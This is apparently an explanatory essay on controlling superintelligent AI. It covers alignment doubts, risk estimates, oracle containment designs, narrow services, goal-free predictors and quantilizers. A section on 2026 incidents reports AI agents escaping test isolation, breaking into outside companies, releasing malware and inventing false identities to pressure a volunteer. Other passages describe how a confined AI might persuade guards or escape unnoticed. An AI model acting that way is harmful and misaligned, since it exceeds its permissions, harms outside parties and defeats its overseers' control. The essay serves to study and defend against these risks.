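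Irving bases some of this distrust on experience. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that mainly answered factual questions and had learned fairly well to avoid racist statements. After the team also trained it on poetry, it still answered questions politely but would readily write racist poems, so its good behaviour had not carried over to the new kind of task. Irving remembers disagreeing about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who expected that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving accepts that larger models have become better at carrying good behaviour over to new situations, but he thinks companies rely on this too much.

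The Sparrow story is a single anecdote about an old model, and developers noticed the problem as soon as they looked at the poems. Its relevance to superintelligence depends on people being unable to spot such problems by inspecting a system's output. AI also overtakes people in one subject after another rather than all at once, which lets researchers study the shift in stages. Mathematics has probably come first. BetaKit's report on the second Hinton lecture (2026) recounts Christiano's claim that AI produced more mathematical progress in October than people had made in the previous decade. But mathematicians can check proofs mechanically, so success in supervising AI there would reveal little about supervising a system that gives political advice.

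An example from the US Senate illustrates the third premise. Irving recalls that Lyndon Johnson, as majority leader, could choose when to call a vote. He sat in the chamber while senators wandered in and out, called the vote when enough of his opponents had gone for a snack, and won. He broke no rule but had noticed what the rules allowed. An equally sharp opponent could have exposed the trick and had the rule changed. The companies hope that AI supervisors will play this role, but they will do so only if they are honest themselves.

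Christiano is less hopeful about present methods. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026), he says that human feedback "will probably break down at some point" and that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together could have much better odds. If three methods each had a 40 per cent chance of working, and failed independently, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.6³). But they might not fail independently. If models change their behaviour when they surpass their supervisors, then character training, AI supervision and monitoring could all fail for the same reason.

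Irving's argument shows that evidence is missing, which does not establish that control will fail. But it undermines the claim that today's well-behaved models prove the plan works.

### What intelligence can do without experiments

A system benefits from finding a weakness only if it can exploit it. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence alone gives a system little power. The system also needs knowledge, much of which comes only from slow experiments, and access, meaning the actions that its permissions and tools allow. Without a laboratory, a brilliant system cannot find out which of its ideas for a new weapon would work, and even if it knew, it could not act on that knowledge without the necessary tools and permissions.

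Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, puts a limit on the advantage in mathematical form. An agent has a pool of ideas to test, of which a fraction r are productive. With probability β it picks the best productive idea, and otherwise it picks at random. The chance that its next test is productive is therefore

π = β + (1 − β)r.

The number β represents intelligence, say 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher. If one idea in ten is productive, their chances of finding a productive idea are 0.91 and 0.19, so the superintelligence finds productive ideas 4.8 times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, the ratio rises towards 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1) but never exceeds it, however hard the problem is.

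He then ran simulations in which agents searched an artificial landscape of ideas. When each test took 100 times as long, to represent physical rather than digital experiments, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish, up from 9.4. Waiting for authorisation also reduced the advantage of greater intelligence. In the digital setting, the superintelligence finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary agent when neither needed permission, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required it.

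This result depends partly on how Luuk set up the model. In the model, intelligence affects only which idea the agent tests next, and each test takes the same time for everyone. But a clever scientist can also design an experiment that settles twenty questions at once, or find the answer in data that others have already collected. The ceiling of 9 also depends on the chosen values of β. Compared with an agent that chooses almost at random, Luuk's ceiling is 1,000, and his simulated superintelligence finished 82 times as fast.

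Even so, his main point holds for physical technology. Cells take time to grow and factories take time to build, so a system that needed a new biological weapon or a fleet of robots would have to wait for them. This counts against stories in which a superintelligence gains world power over a weekend by inventing new technology.

It is a much weaker objection to the route that Christiano fears. Luuk accepts that digital tests are fast, and he does not dispute that a capable system could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure. He also describes a route to catastrophe in which the dangerous equipment already exists and only a narrow barrier of authorisation protects it. Breaking into computers fits both descriptions, and AI systems did it repeatedly in 2026. In the lecture that BetaKit covered, Christiano also imagined billions of AI systems that think much faster than people, run manipulation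 campaigns and commandeer robots that humans have built. He added that shutting them down would require many people to agree, and that the systems could disrupt that agreement. This part of his argument is speculation, but the scenario does not require new physics or a secret laboratory.

### One attempt or many

Irving sees a basic asymmetry between making AI capable and making it safe. A failed capability experiment produces a weak model, and the developers try again, but they may not be able to try again if an alignment experiment fails badly enough. Yudkowsky devoted a May 2026 essay to this problem, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), and Shapira (2026) discussed it that week in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy & Liron's Bet*.

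The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the strongest reply in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and demand proof of reliability before trusting them with anything important. They argue that a system that misread its instructions badly enough to turn the Earth into paperclips would have failed at many smaller jobs first, so nobody would have put it in charge of a factory. They also distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that people can withhold power from a capable system through limited permissions, audits and automatic cut-offs, whether or not it is aligned.

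The second half of their case has held up well, and Luuk reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The first half has a gap, because it covers only the moment when a customer decides to trust a product. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer was involved. A developer can't wait for a system to prove reliable in small jobs if the danger begins during training. A system that hides its cheating might also pass those jobs.

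How many attempts people get depends largely on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly, developers can check whether their methods still work on many systems, each only slightly more capable than the last. If AI systems take over AI research, the jumps in capability between systems could become very large. Christiano thinks that within six months of full automation there could be more progress in algorithms than in almost the whole decade since researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, though he calls the evidence very uncertain. Patel reports that Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50 per cent. Shah's hope that developers will fix problems as they appear is far more reasonable in the slower future that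 Erdil thinks most likely than in Kokotajlo's faster one.

### What experts believe

Some experts reject the whole argument. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan says that he can't rule out extinction by AI but puts it in the same category as an alien invasion. He calls it a made-up risk that people believe in because of films, unlike biological warfare. Kaplan takes the technology seriously, and has suggested that general human-level AI may already exist. But even if people believe in the risk because of films, it could still be real, and the influence of films doesn't explain what OpenAI's agents did in July.

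The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in February, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The summer's incidents later showed that agents could seize part of a developer's own computer systems, but not that they could keep it against people determined to take it back. The report's judgement about capabilities therefore still seems right, though by a smaller margin.

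The largest survey of AI researchers is older, from autumn 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Either the two groups happened to differ or, more probably, mentioning a specific cause made the danger easier to imagine. Most people invited did not respond, and those who did had not seen the systems of 2026.

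Carlsmith's method makes it easier to see where people disagree. In the 2021 report behind his talk, he split the risk by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build capable AI agents that plan strategically (65 per cent);
- people have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent);
- aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40 per cent);
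- some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways (65 per cent);
- this grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent);
- the result is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Shah, Irving, Luuk and Christiano disagree mostly about how hard alignment is and whether people could stop a failure from growing, the two questions to which Carlsmith assigned 40 per cent each. Doubling only those two figures would raise the 5 per cent result to 21 per cent, and halving them would lower it to a little over 1 per cent.

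## Isolating the system and limiting it to answers

Containment, a form of capability control, means keeping a system from affecting the world except through channels its operators allow. One channel is physical access, which includes any machinery the system controls, the hardware it runs on, and staff who could connect a cable or memory stick to it. Another is network access, which includes every link to another computer, even an indirect one through an online service. The third is the system's answers, which people read and act on. Operators can in principle cut off machinery and networks by keeping the system in a locked room with no cables, but they have to let the answers out because those are the reason for running the system.

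An extreme way to contain a superintelligence is to build it inside a simulated world that nothing can leave. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that such a leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless. A system that is useful or even interesting to people must have some effect on them, and as soon as they observe the simulation, information has left it. The system could use that information to influence them, for instance by describing the diseases it could cure if they let it out.

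Chalmers adds that operators would have to stop information from getting in. A system that has read human writing can work out how people think and what might persuade them to release it. Developers have already given up this precaution by training language models on enormous quantities of human text. Chalmers thinks a superintelligence that wanted to leave its virtual world would almost certainly succeed. He still recommends virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems, since people could study those systems for a while before giving them control over anything real.

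There is little direct evidence that a confined system could persuade people to release it. In a few informal games, one person played the AI and tried to persuade another, who played the guard, to let it out. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, mention that the AI player won surprisingly often. These were not controlled experiments, and people who volunteer for such a game may be unusual. But the games may also understate the risk, because the AI player was only human and the guard knew to expect persuasion.

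### Oracles and the length of an answer

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways of controlling one in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

Operators can put the hardware in a sealed room, but the answers could still cause harm. They can deny the people who read the answers any power to release the system. But a reader might persuade a colleague who has that power, or might carry out a harmful plan that looks like good advice, which would not require the system's release. Operators can also wipe the system's memory after each question so that it cannot manipulate the same person over several weeks. A capable system might still infer its situation from the question alone, and wiping its memory would prevent it from building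 on earlier work. Operators can also put the same question to several oracles and compare the answers. Agreement is reassuring only if the oracles would not all give the same deceptive answer, which they might do if their training was similar.

The effect of shortening the answers is easier to measure. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, enough to choose between two outcomes. Suppose a city asks an oracle whether to build a flood barrier at the northern or southern end of an estuary. Engineers have already confirmed that either location would be acceptable, so if the oracle lies, the city gets the worse of two acceptable barriers.

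Even a yes-or-no answer can be dangerous. If the operators ask, "Is it safe to connect you to the internet?", a false "yes" could be disastrous. The flood question is safe because the city has prepared for either answer, even a false one.

This kind of preparation quickly becomes impossible as answers get longer. An answer of n bits can lead to 2ⁿ outcomes. Ten bits allow 1,024, and an engineer who spent an hour preparing for each would need about half a working year. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow 1,048,576, which would take the same engineer more than 500 years.

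Suppose the city asks the oracle to design the barrier. A one-megabyte design file contains about 8 million bits, so the number of possible files has about 2.4 million digits. The engineers can judge only the design they receive, and a superintelligence might hide a weakness where they would not think to look. But a design is worth far more to the city than advice on where to put the barrier, so the restriction that makes the oracle safe removes most of its value.

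Some long answers avoid this problem. The mathematics department's proof could run to many megabytes, but if a program checks it and reports only "valid" or "invalid", the staff receive one bit. A "valid" result would show them that the conjecture was true, but not why. Anyone who then read the proof to understand it would reopen the channel. There is no equivalent of a proof checker for flood barriers.

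### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke turned these ideas into two precise designs. They make worst-case assumptions: the oracle can be arbitrarily intelligent, it gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and it could write at least one message that would eventually lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle that maximises reward will write such a message.

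Their low-bandwidth oracle cannot, because it has to choose from a list of permitted answers that contains nothing capable of leading to its release. People act on the choice, see how well it turned out, and then give the reward. For example, the list might contain the companies on a stock exchange, and the question might be which share will do best over the next week. If the list has N companies and the chosen one finishes in position r, the reward is

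R = (N − r) / (N − 1).

With five companies, picking the winner earns 1, picking the runner-up earns 0.75, and picking the worst earns 0.

The design suits choices among a modest number of options where people can later judge the result. It can also handle some questions that have no obvious right answer. To find the most promising research project on a list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle based on how much better its choice does. They would let people judge "better" subjectively. That seems risky with a superintelligence, which might choose the project most likely to impress the judges.

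The design works badly when announcing the answer changes the result. If investors hear that the oracle has picked a certain share, they may buy it and make the prediction come true, so its answer would determine which company wins. Good questions have the same best answer whether or not anyone announces it.

Several short answers can also add up to a long one. Suppose operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half would be harmless alone, but together they could form a dangerous message, and both oracles would gain if it led to their release. Armstrong and O'Rourke regard this as safe only if people can verify the first half, reward the first oracle for it and shut that oracle down before starting the second. They also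 require each oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer, because otherwise a single oracle could spread a dangerous message over many answers.

The list makes any single answer safe, whatever the oracle's goals, as long as people have drawn up the list correctly and can accept every item on it. This advantage shrinks over a long series of answers, because safety again depends partly on the oracle's goals.

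### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle can give long answers. It gets a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote. Each question goes as follows.

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. A random draw decides whether people will see it. Suppose they see it 99 times in 100.
3. If they are going to see it, the operators first shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and then read the answer.
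4. If they are not, the answer stays hidden permanently. An automatic system waits for the true result, compares it with the answer and gives the reward.

Let F be the true value of whatever the question asks about, such as a share price in three months' time, and let o be the oracle's answer. The reward is then

R = I × S(F, o), for example with S(F, o) = −(F − o)²,

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. The squared error encourages honest estimates. If F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, answering 6 gives an average score of −4, while answering 4 gives −8.

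The oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because its reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer. Manipulation would also make the answer less accurate on the rare occasions when nobody reads it and the reward depends on accuracy. An oracle that maximises this reward therefore predicts what will happen if nobody sees its prediction. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing which events can affect the reward. What happens in the world where people read the answer cannot affect it, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

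Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on 26 imaginary companies, using a small neural network to predict profits. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, a prediction of 6 led to an actual profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned to predict 6, the profit if no one read the prediction, so its public forecasts stayed wrong. An oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts would do best to predict 10.5, because the profit would then rise to 10.5, but in a real market this would mean moving prices to make its own forecasts accurate.

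The experiment shows that the arithmetic works in a very simple network that had no way to manipulate anyone, but it provides no evidence about a superintelligence.

Such an oracle would be good at forecasts that can later be scored against an instrument or a public record. It could be especially useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can use to keep the predicted events from happening. If the oracle predicts that an epidemic would kill 40,000 people if nobody heard the forecast, health officials can act on it, and the forecast will have been useful if their response makes the actual number much lower.

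This approach is much less useful for advice or designs. A question about whether a medical treatment will work gets a meaningful answer only if somebody would test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. To reward a barrier design that nobody reads, an automatic system would have to build or simulate the barrier and score it. Building it would let an unchecked design affect the physical world, and a simulation would be limited by the skill of the people who wrote it.

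Training also takes many questions, because the oracle in the experiment learned only from hidden answers. If 1 answer in 100 stays hidden, 1,000 lessons require 100,000 questions. Nor can the operators just ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first could anticipate this and start predicting a world in which people had read the second answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers stay hidden only in the imaginary world that the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. Developers would then have to make sure the system plans in the world they specified.

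The larger difficulty is that this design allows for an oracle with dangerous capabilities but assumes that it maximises the reward its designers wrote down, one question at a time. As the previous section explained, training may leave a system with some other goal. A system whose goal was to influence people would have 99 chances in 100 to do so, and might not be deterred by a poor score on the hundredth. Both oracle designs also assume that the physical and network barriers hold perfectly.

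### How isolation fared in 2026

The barriers around real AI systems have not been perfect. During 2026, four leading AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into the computers of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a target that the testers have prepared. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. All the models involved were agents, so the cases are weak evidence about oracles, but they show that even experienced organisations can fail to close a network channel.

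The most serious case was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as "highly isolated", with no direct internet access. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and left out the filters that block such activity in its products. The agents reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data while looking for answers to the test. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had offered to the public, also took part.

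OpenAI took ten days to trace the attack to its own agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the intrusion began on 10 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about activity on its own systems on 19 July, and the company connected this activity to the attack the next day. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

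Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs of trouble. An OpenAI team noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who responded to a related security incident in early July did not know how much that mattered. Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out both the early signs and the following week, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

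OpenAI later tested how much its missing safeguards would have helped. With the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI itself, and a monitor is easier to design after engineers have studied the attack it needs to catch. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small for heavy use. For example, if safeguards cut the attack rate from 1 run in 10 to 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 runs would still produce about ten attacks.

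The attack was also clumsy. Agents interfered with each other's work, and their heavy activity had earlier caused an outage in an internal service, which led staff to investigate. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in. Breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the others' scores. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, so its operators could not count on a similar outage to warn them.

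### Breaches through an open door

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the cases at Anthropic and Meta to configuration errors that left the internet accessible to the models, whereas in OpenAI's case an agent found its own way online.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar failures. In six of them, its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the environment. The models had kept their safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that accompany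 its public products.

Six runs in 141,006 is only about 1 in 23,500, but the earliest, from April, went unnoticed until late July. Anthropic found the runs only because it went looking, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them either. In the most damaging case, a model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real company data.

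Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. This fairly describes how the models got online, but less so what they did next. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, eventually recognised that its target was real but carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not and released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish a trend.

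Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that its case also involved Irregular, which had accidentally given a model access to the internet. According to a press report quoted by Willison (2026), Google later acknowledged that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Developers that rely on the same outside firm for testing can end up with the same faults in their safeguards.

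The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models, in which the models tried to break into simulated networks with the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American reports that the agents did not break out of the institute's isolated machines. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of its first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

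Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, out of its 43, and GPT-5.6 Sol for one, out of its 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs. These figures should not be read as rates for normal use. Most of the actions belonged to one connected effort, in which later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. In some runs, AISI's instructions had also mistakenly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to succeed honestly.

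### From these systems to a superintelligence

A superintelligence could escape any enclosure that a weaker system can escape. It might also escape an enclosure that holds the weaker system, by finding a flaw nobody else has noticed. The events of 2026 are therefore strong evidence against relying on the kind of software isolation that OpenAI used in July. A year without incidents would have been much weaker evidence in its favour.

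None of these breaches tested the strictest containment, a computer in a sealed room with no network connection. The operators had also deliberately removed several safeguards and did not use all the monitoring methods they had. Good practice could clearly have prevented some of the incidents, so they do not show that containment is hopeless. But these are only the failures that somebody noticed. A superintelligence could escape quietly and erase its traces, and counting known incidents cannot show how often that would happen.

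Stricter isolation has a drawback, because the openings served a purpose. OpenAI's agents needed to install software, and AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI now requires staff to justify that access each time and is building finer controls that should preserve some of the realism. OpenAI, which paused part of its training after the attack, is building more isolated environments and more barriers between them and the internet. These changes reduce the number of channels but will make some of the tests less realistic.

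Companies have commercial reasons to give AI systems more channels. In a passage Willison quotes, the cryptographer Matthew Green compares the July agents with personal assistants that have access to people's email, workplace chat and shared documents. Assistants can pass messages to one another through the tools they use for their work, without the hidden channel that the test agents needed. Green worries that harmful instructions could spread from assistant to assistant like a computer worm. A company could prevent this by cutting off its assistant's access to email and documents, but the assistant could then no longer answer a customer's messages or edit a shared report.

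## Designs meant to make the system safer

A company can't fully isolate an AI assistant that answers its email, so safety also depends on how developers built the assistant. Researchers have proposed systems that have no goals of their own, that pursue their goals less hard, or that willingly accept correction. Support for these designs comes mostly from mathematics and small experiments, with some tests of current models.

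### Narrow services instead of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether a superintelligence has to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) notes that studies of the subject usually imagine a single mind that makes decisions like an idealised human. He starts instead from how companies make AI. In his slides for a workshop that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he argues that AI research and development consists of many separate tasks, and that companies can automate these tasks to develop further AI faster. Eventually there would be an AI service for nearly every task, including creating new services. Such a collection would count as a superintelligence, because the definition covers groups of systems.

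In a sentence that Pablo (2022) quotes in an online encyclopedia entry, Drexler calls agents "a class of service-providing products" and denies that progress depends on them, though he doesn't claim that they are impossible.

A firm developing a vaccine could use one AI service to propose molecules, another to predict which are toxic, and a third to plan laboratory tests. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes such services as built for specific, bounded tasks. The toxicity service doesn't need money or extra computers for its task, and it doesn't need to stay on after it has answered. Staff can also compare its forecasts with a competing service's before they order anything.

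In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting a narrow system further by training it only on data for its own task and letting it act only in its own field, for instance by operating only a drug-discovery robot. They warn that several narrow systems might still collude.

The weak point is the connection between services. If the firm writes a program that passes each service's output to the next and repeats the cycle until a vaccine works, the whole system acts over many steps towards a goal, which makes it an agent even though none of its parts is one. Having staff approve every hand-off can prevent this, but it slows the work, and a competitor that skips these approvals may finish first.

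Drexler was right that companies would automate AI research one task at a time, as OpenAI's figures for its research agents show. But they have done it with a few general models that can also write poetry and discuss tax law. Such a model keeps its other abilities when a firm uses it to forecast toxicity, so only its permissions and instructions limit it to that task.

### A predictor with no goals

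Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system with general intelligence but no goals. They say agency depends on three things: the actions open to a system, its drive towards some outcomes over others, and its intelligence. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear, so removing any one would prevent most cases of loss of control. Scientist AI has no preferred outcome, and its only action is to report probabilities.

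It has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. The weight of each theory depends on how well it fits the data and how short it is:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits).

If two theories fit equally well but one is 10 bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The chance that an action does harm is then

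P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory),

where the sum runs over all the theories.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. Before the agent may act, the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and a separate program compares the estimates with fixed limits. Suppose two theories explain how the company's computers behave. One, with 70 per cent of the weight, gives the patch a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a serious failure, while the other, with 30 per cent, gives it a 40 per cent chance. The weighted average is about 12 per cent, so a limit of 1 per cent would block the patch. A system that adopted only the more likely theory would report 0.1 per cent and allow it. Bengio and colleagues say that ordinary training often produces this kind of overconfidence, because a network can score just as well by committing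 to a single explanation.

Several features are meant to stop the predictor from developing goals. It learns from a fixed body of data, and nothing that happens in the world after a prediction affects its training. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Users can ask it to assume that nobody will act on the answer, as the counterfactual oracle does. The training data also distinguish between someone having written a statement and the statement being true. For example, an engineer's note that a patch is safe shows only that the engineer wrote it, and the predictor has to work out whether the engineer was right, mistaken or lying.

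*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, turns these ideas into a formal argument. It claims that the constraints that make the predictor accurate also make coordinated deception harder. For example, to avoid contradicting itself, a predictor that hid the danger of the patch would also have to give false answers about whether the backups would survive, whether customers would lose data and whether the engineers would later regret installing it.

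The argument is strongest for an ideal predictor. Bengio and colleagues expect hard guarantees only in the limit, as computing power grows, and they say that researchers have so far used the relevant methods only for specialised theories, in networks much smaller than the leading models. Nobody knows how close to the ideal a predictor that can be built in practice would come. Bengio set up a nonprofit, LawZero, to build such a predictor. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported its launch, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the formal argument that July. The argument gives a reason to build the predictor, which would still need to be tested.

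If a predictor is used as a guard, the small risks it allows can add up over many actions. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a one in a million chance of catastrophe, and an agent takes 10,000 actions a day. If every action came close to the limit, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 97 per cent. To keep the yearly risk below one in a thousand, the limit would have to be about one in 3.65 billion. No experiment could confirm that the predictor's estimates are right at that level, so people would have to trust the theory behind them.

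The guard also has to be at least as capable as the agent, according to Bengio and colleagues, or the agent could find actions that the guard misjudges. To protect themselves from a superintelligent agent this way, developers would therefore need a superintelligent predictor first.

### The demand for agents

The most common objection to both proposals is that agents are more useful, so companies will build them anyway. A predictor can estimate whether a patch will work, but a company also wants a system that can install it. Bengio largely accepts this objection. He told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and they think competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems.

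Someone could also easily turn the predictor into an agent with a short program that asks it what an agent would do next to reach a certain goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that its guarantees cover only the predictor itself and do not prevent people from using it inside an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the predictor to screen questions and answers for danger, but the system's owner could switch that copy off. They say that solving this problem will take laws and treaties as well as technical measures.

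The objection shows that we can't expect predictors to simply replace agents. It is much weaker against using a predictor as a guard, because that design assumes there will be agents. A company that already runs agents would lose some speed and pay for a second model, but its agents would still install its patches.

It also matters less for scientific research, where people often want an explanation or a good experiment and can do the rest themselves. Bengio and colleagues think a predictor could choose informative experiments without pursuing any goal in the world. They also hope countries will agree more easily to limit dangerous agents if they can get many of the benefits without those agents. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about politics, and countries would still disagree about who might secretly build an agent.

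### Choosing at random from the best options

An agent with goals might be less dangerous if it did not look for the best way to achieve them, because the highest-scoring plan is often one that exploits a mistake in the scoring. Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the design.

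1. Start with a trusted range of actions and the probability of each, for example everything a competent person might do in the same situation.
2. Rank the actions by how well the system expects them to score.
3. Keep only the top fraction q of the range.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

Suppose a system has to make money on the stock market, and a human trader would be equally likely to follow any of 10,000 plans. The most profitable one would also crash the market. The trader would follow it 1 time in 10,000, while a system that maximises profit would choose it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the most profitable 1% of plans, which is 100 plans here, so it would choose it 1 time in 100.

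The general rule follows from the fact that the quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted range, Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer and c(a) is the harm it does, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, and so

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted range. With q = 0.01, an expected harm of one in a million becomes at most one in ten thousand. Nobody has to know which actions are harmful, and the bound holds however intelligent the system is, as long as it follows the procedure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected any of them.

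The bound is useful only if ordinary actions in the trusted range are very unlikely to cause a disaster. If they have a 1 in 50 chance of causing one, multiplying by 100 gives a bound of 2, which rules out nothing because no probability can exceed 1. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where trusted ranges would come from. Developers could use records of what people have done when trading shares, but no such records exist for designing a more capable successor to a superintelligence, and what people might try there could be dangerous from the start.

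Safety also conflicts with superhuman results, even when the range is safe. A quantilizer can only choose actions that the range contains. To get a plan that a person would come up with once in a billion attempts, operators need a q of about one in a billion, and the bound then allows up to a billion times the original harm. The method therefore protects people well when they want work somewhat better than a human's, but not when they want the much better work that would be the reason to use a superintelligence.

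MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when they make repeated decisions. If a system applies q = 0.01 separately at each of three steps, it can make a particular sequence of three actions a million times as likely (100 × 100 × 100). Choosing whole plans at once keeps the factor at 100, but then developers need a trusted range of whole plans.

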